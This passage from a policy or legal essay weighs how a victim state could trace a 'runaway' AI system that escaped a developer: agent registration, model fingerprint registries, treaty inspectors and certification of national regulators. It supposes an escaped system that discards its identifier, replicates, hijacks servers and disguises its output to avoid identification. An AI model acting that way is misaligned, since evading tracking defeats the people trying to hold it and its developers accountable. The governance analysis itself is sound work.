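Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI agent to an identified legal person, such as a company. They point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Registration would help V most in proving origin, since an agent's record would lead to a company, and from there to a state.

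States with AI institutes could accept a duty to help victims identify a runaway system by comparing a recovered copy with the models they have tested. The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* creates a similar duty for space objects. A launching state must enter each object in a national register and send the details to the United Nations. If a victim still cannot identify an object that caused damage, other parties to the convention must help as far as feasible, especially those with tracking equipment.

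A runaway system can discard its identifier, and Blycha and colleagues warn about unregistered agents that can replicate. Registration could still help if cloud companies had to refuse to run unregistered agents, because a copy with no identifier would then stand out. If a company in B ran such a copy for weeks and B never enforced the rule, V would have good evidence against B. But the rule would not catch copies that broke into a server and used its processors.

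Registering the models themselves would be harder to evade. Developers could deposit reference fingerprints of their strongest models, including unreleased ones, with a trusted body. V's experts could then test a recovered copy against every registered fingerprint instead of guessing which models exist. A capable system might still disguise its output, and developers would have to trust the body with information about their unreleased models.

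### An international investigator

Even good records are of little use unless someone neutral can collect them. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed an independent consortium to investigate major cyberattacks, with no governments as members. Such a group could examine V's grid, but it would need an invitation to enter a data centre in B or the developer's offices, as METR's researchers did at OpenAI.

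States could create an investigative body by treaty and give it a right of entry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has inspectors, and in 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let it identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and Syria opposed the decision, and Syria refused to cooperate with the investigating team. A body investigating AI incidents could expect similar resistance from any state it suspected.

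Trager and colleagues (2023) suggested a different role for an international body, which would certify that states regulate AI developers properly. It could do this before any disaster occurred. If it had refused to certify A in January because A's inspectors never tested whether developers isolated their models, V would have independent evidence, dated before the escape, that A's measures were inadequate. A could also cite a certificate in its defence, so V's lawyers would want to know how thorough the assessment was.

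Secrecy would be the hardest matter to negotiate. A would fear that inspectors from a rival state might copy the developer's weights, and V would fear that A might use that risk as an excuse to hide everything. The treaty could let A reject individual inspectors but not the whole inspection, and could require the weights to stay in the developer's building. It should also specify what happens if A refuses entry anyway. A fair response would be to reverse the burden of proof only on A's supervision, once V had proved by other means that the system came from A. Presuming that origin from the refusal would be too harsh, because an innocent state might also keep inspectors out to protect its secrets.
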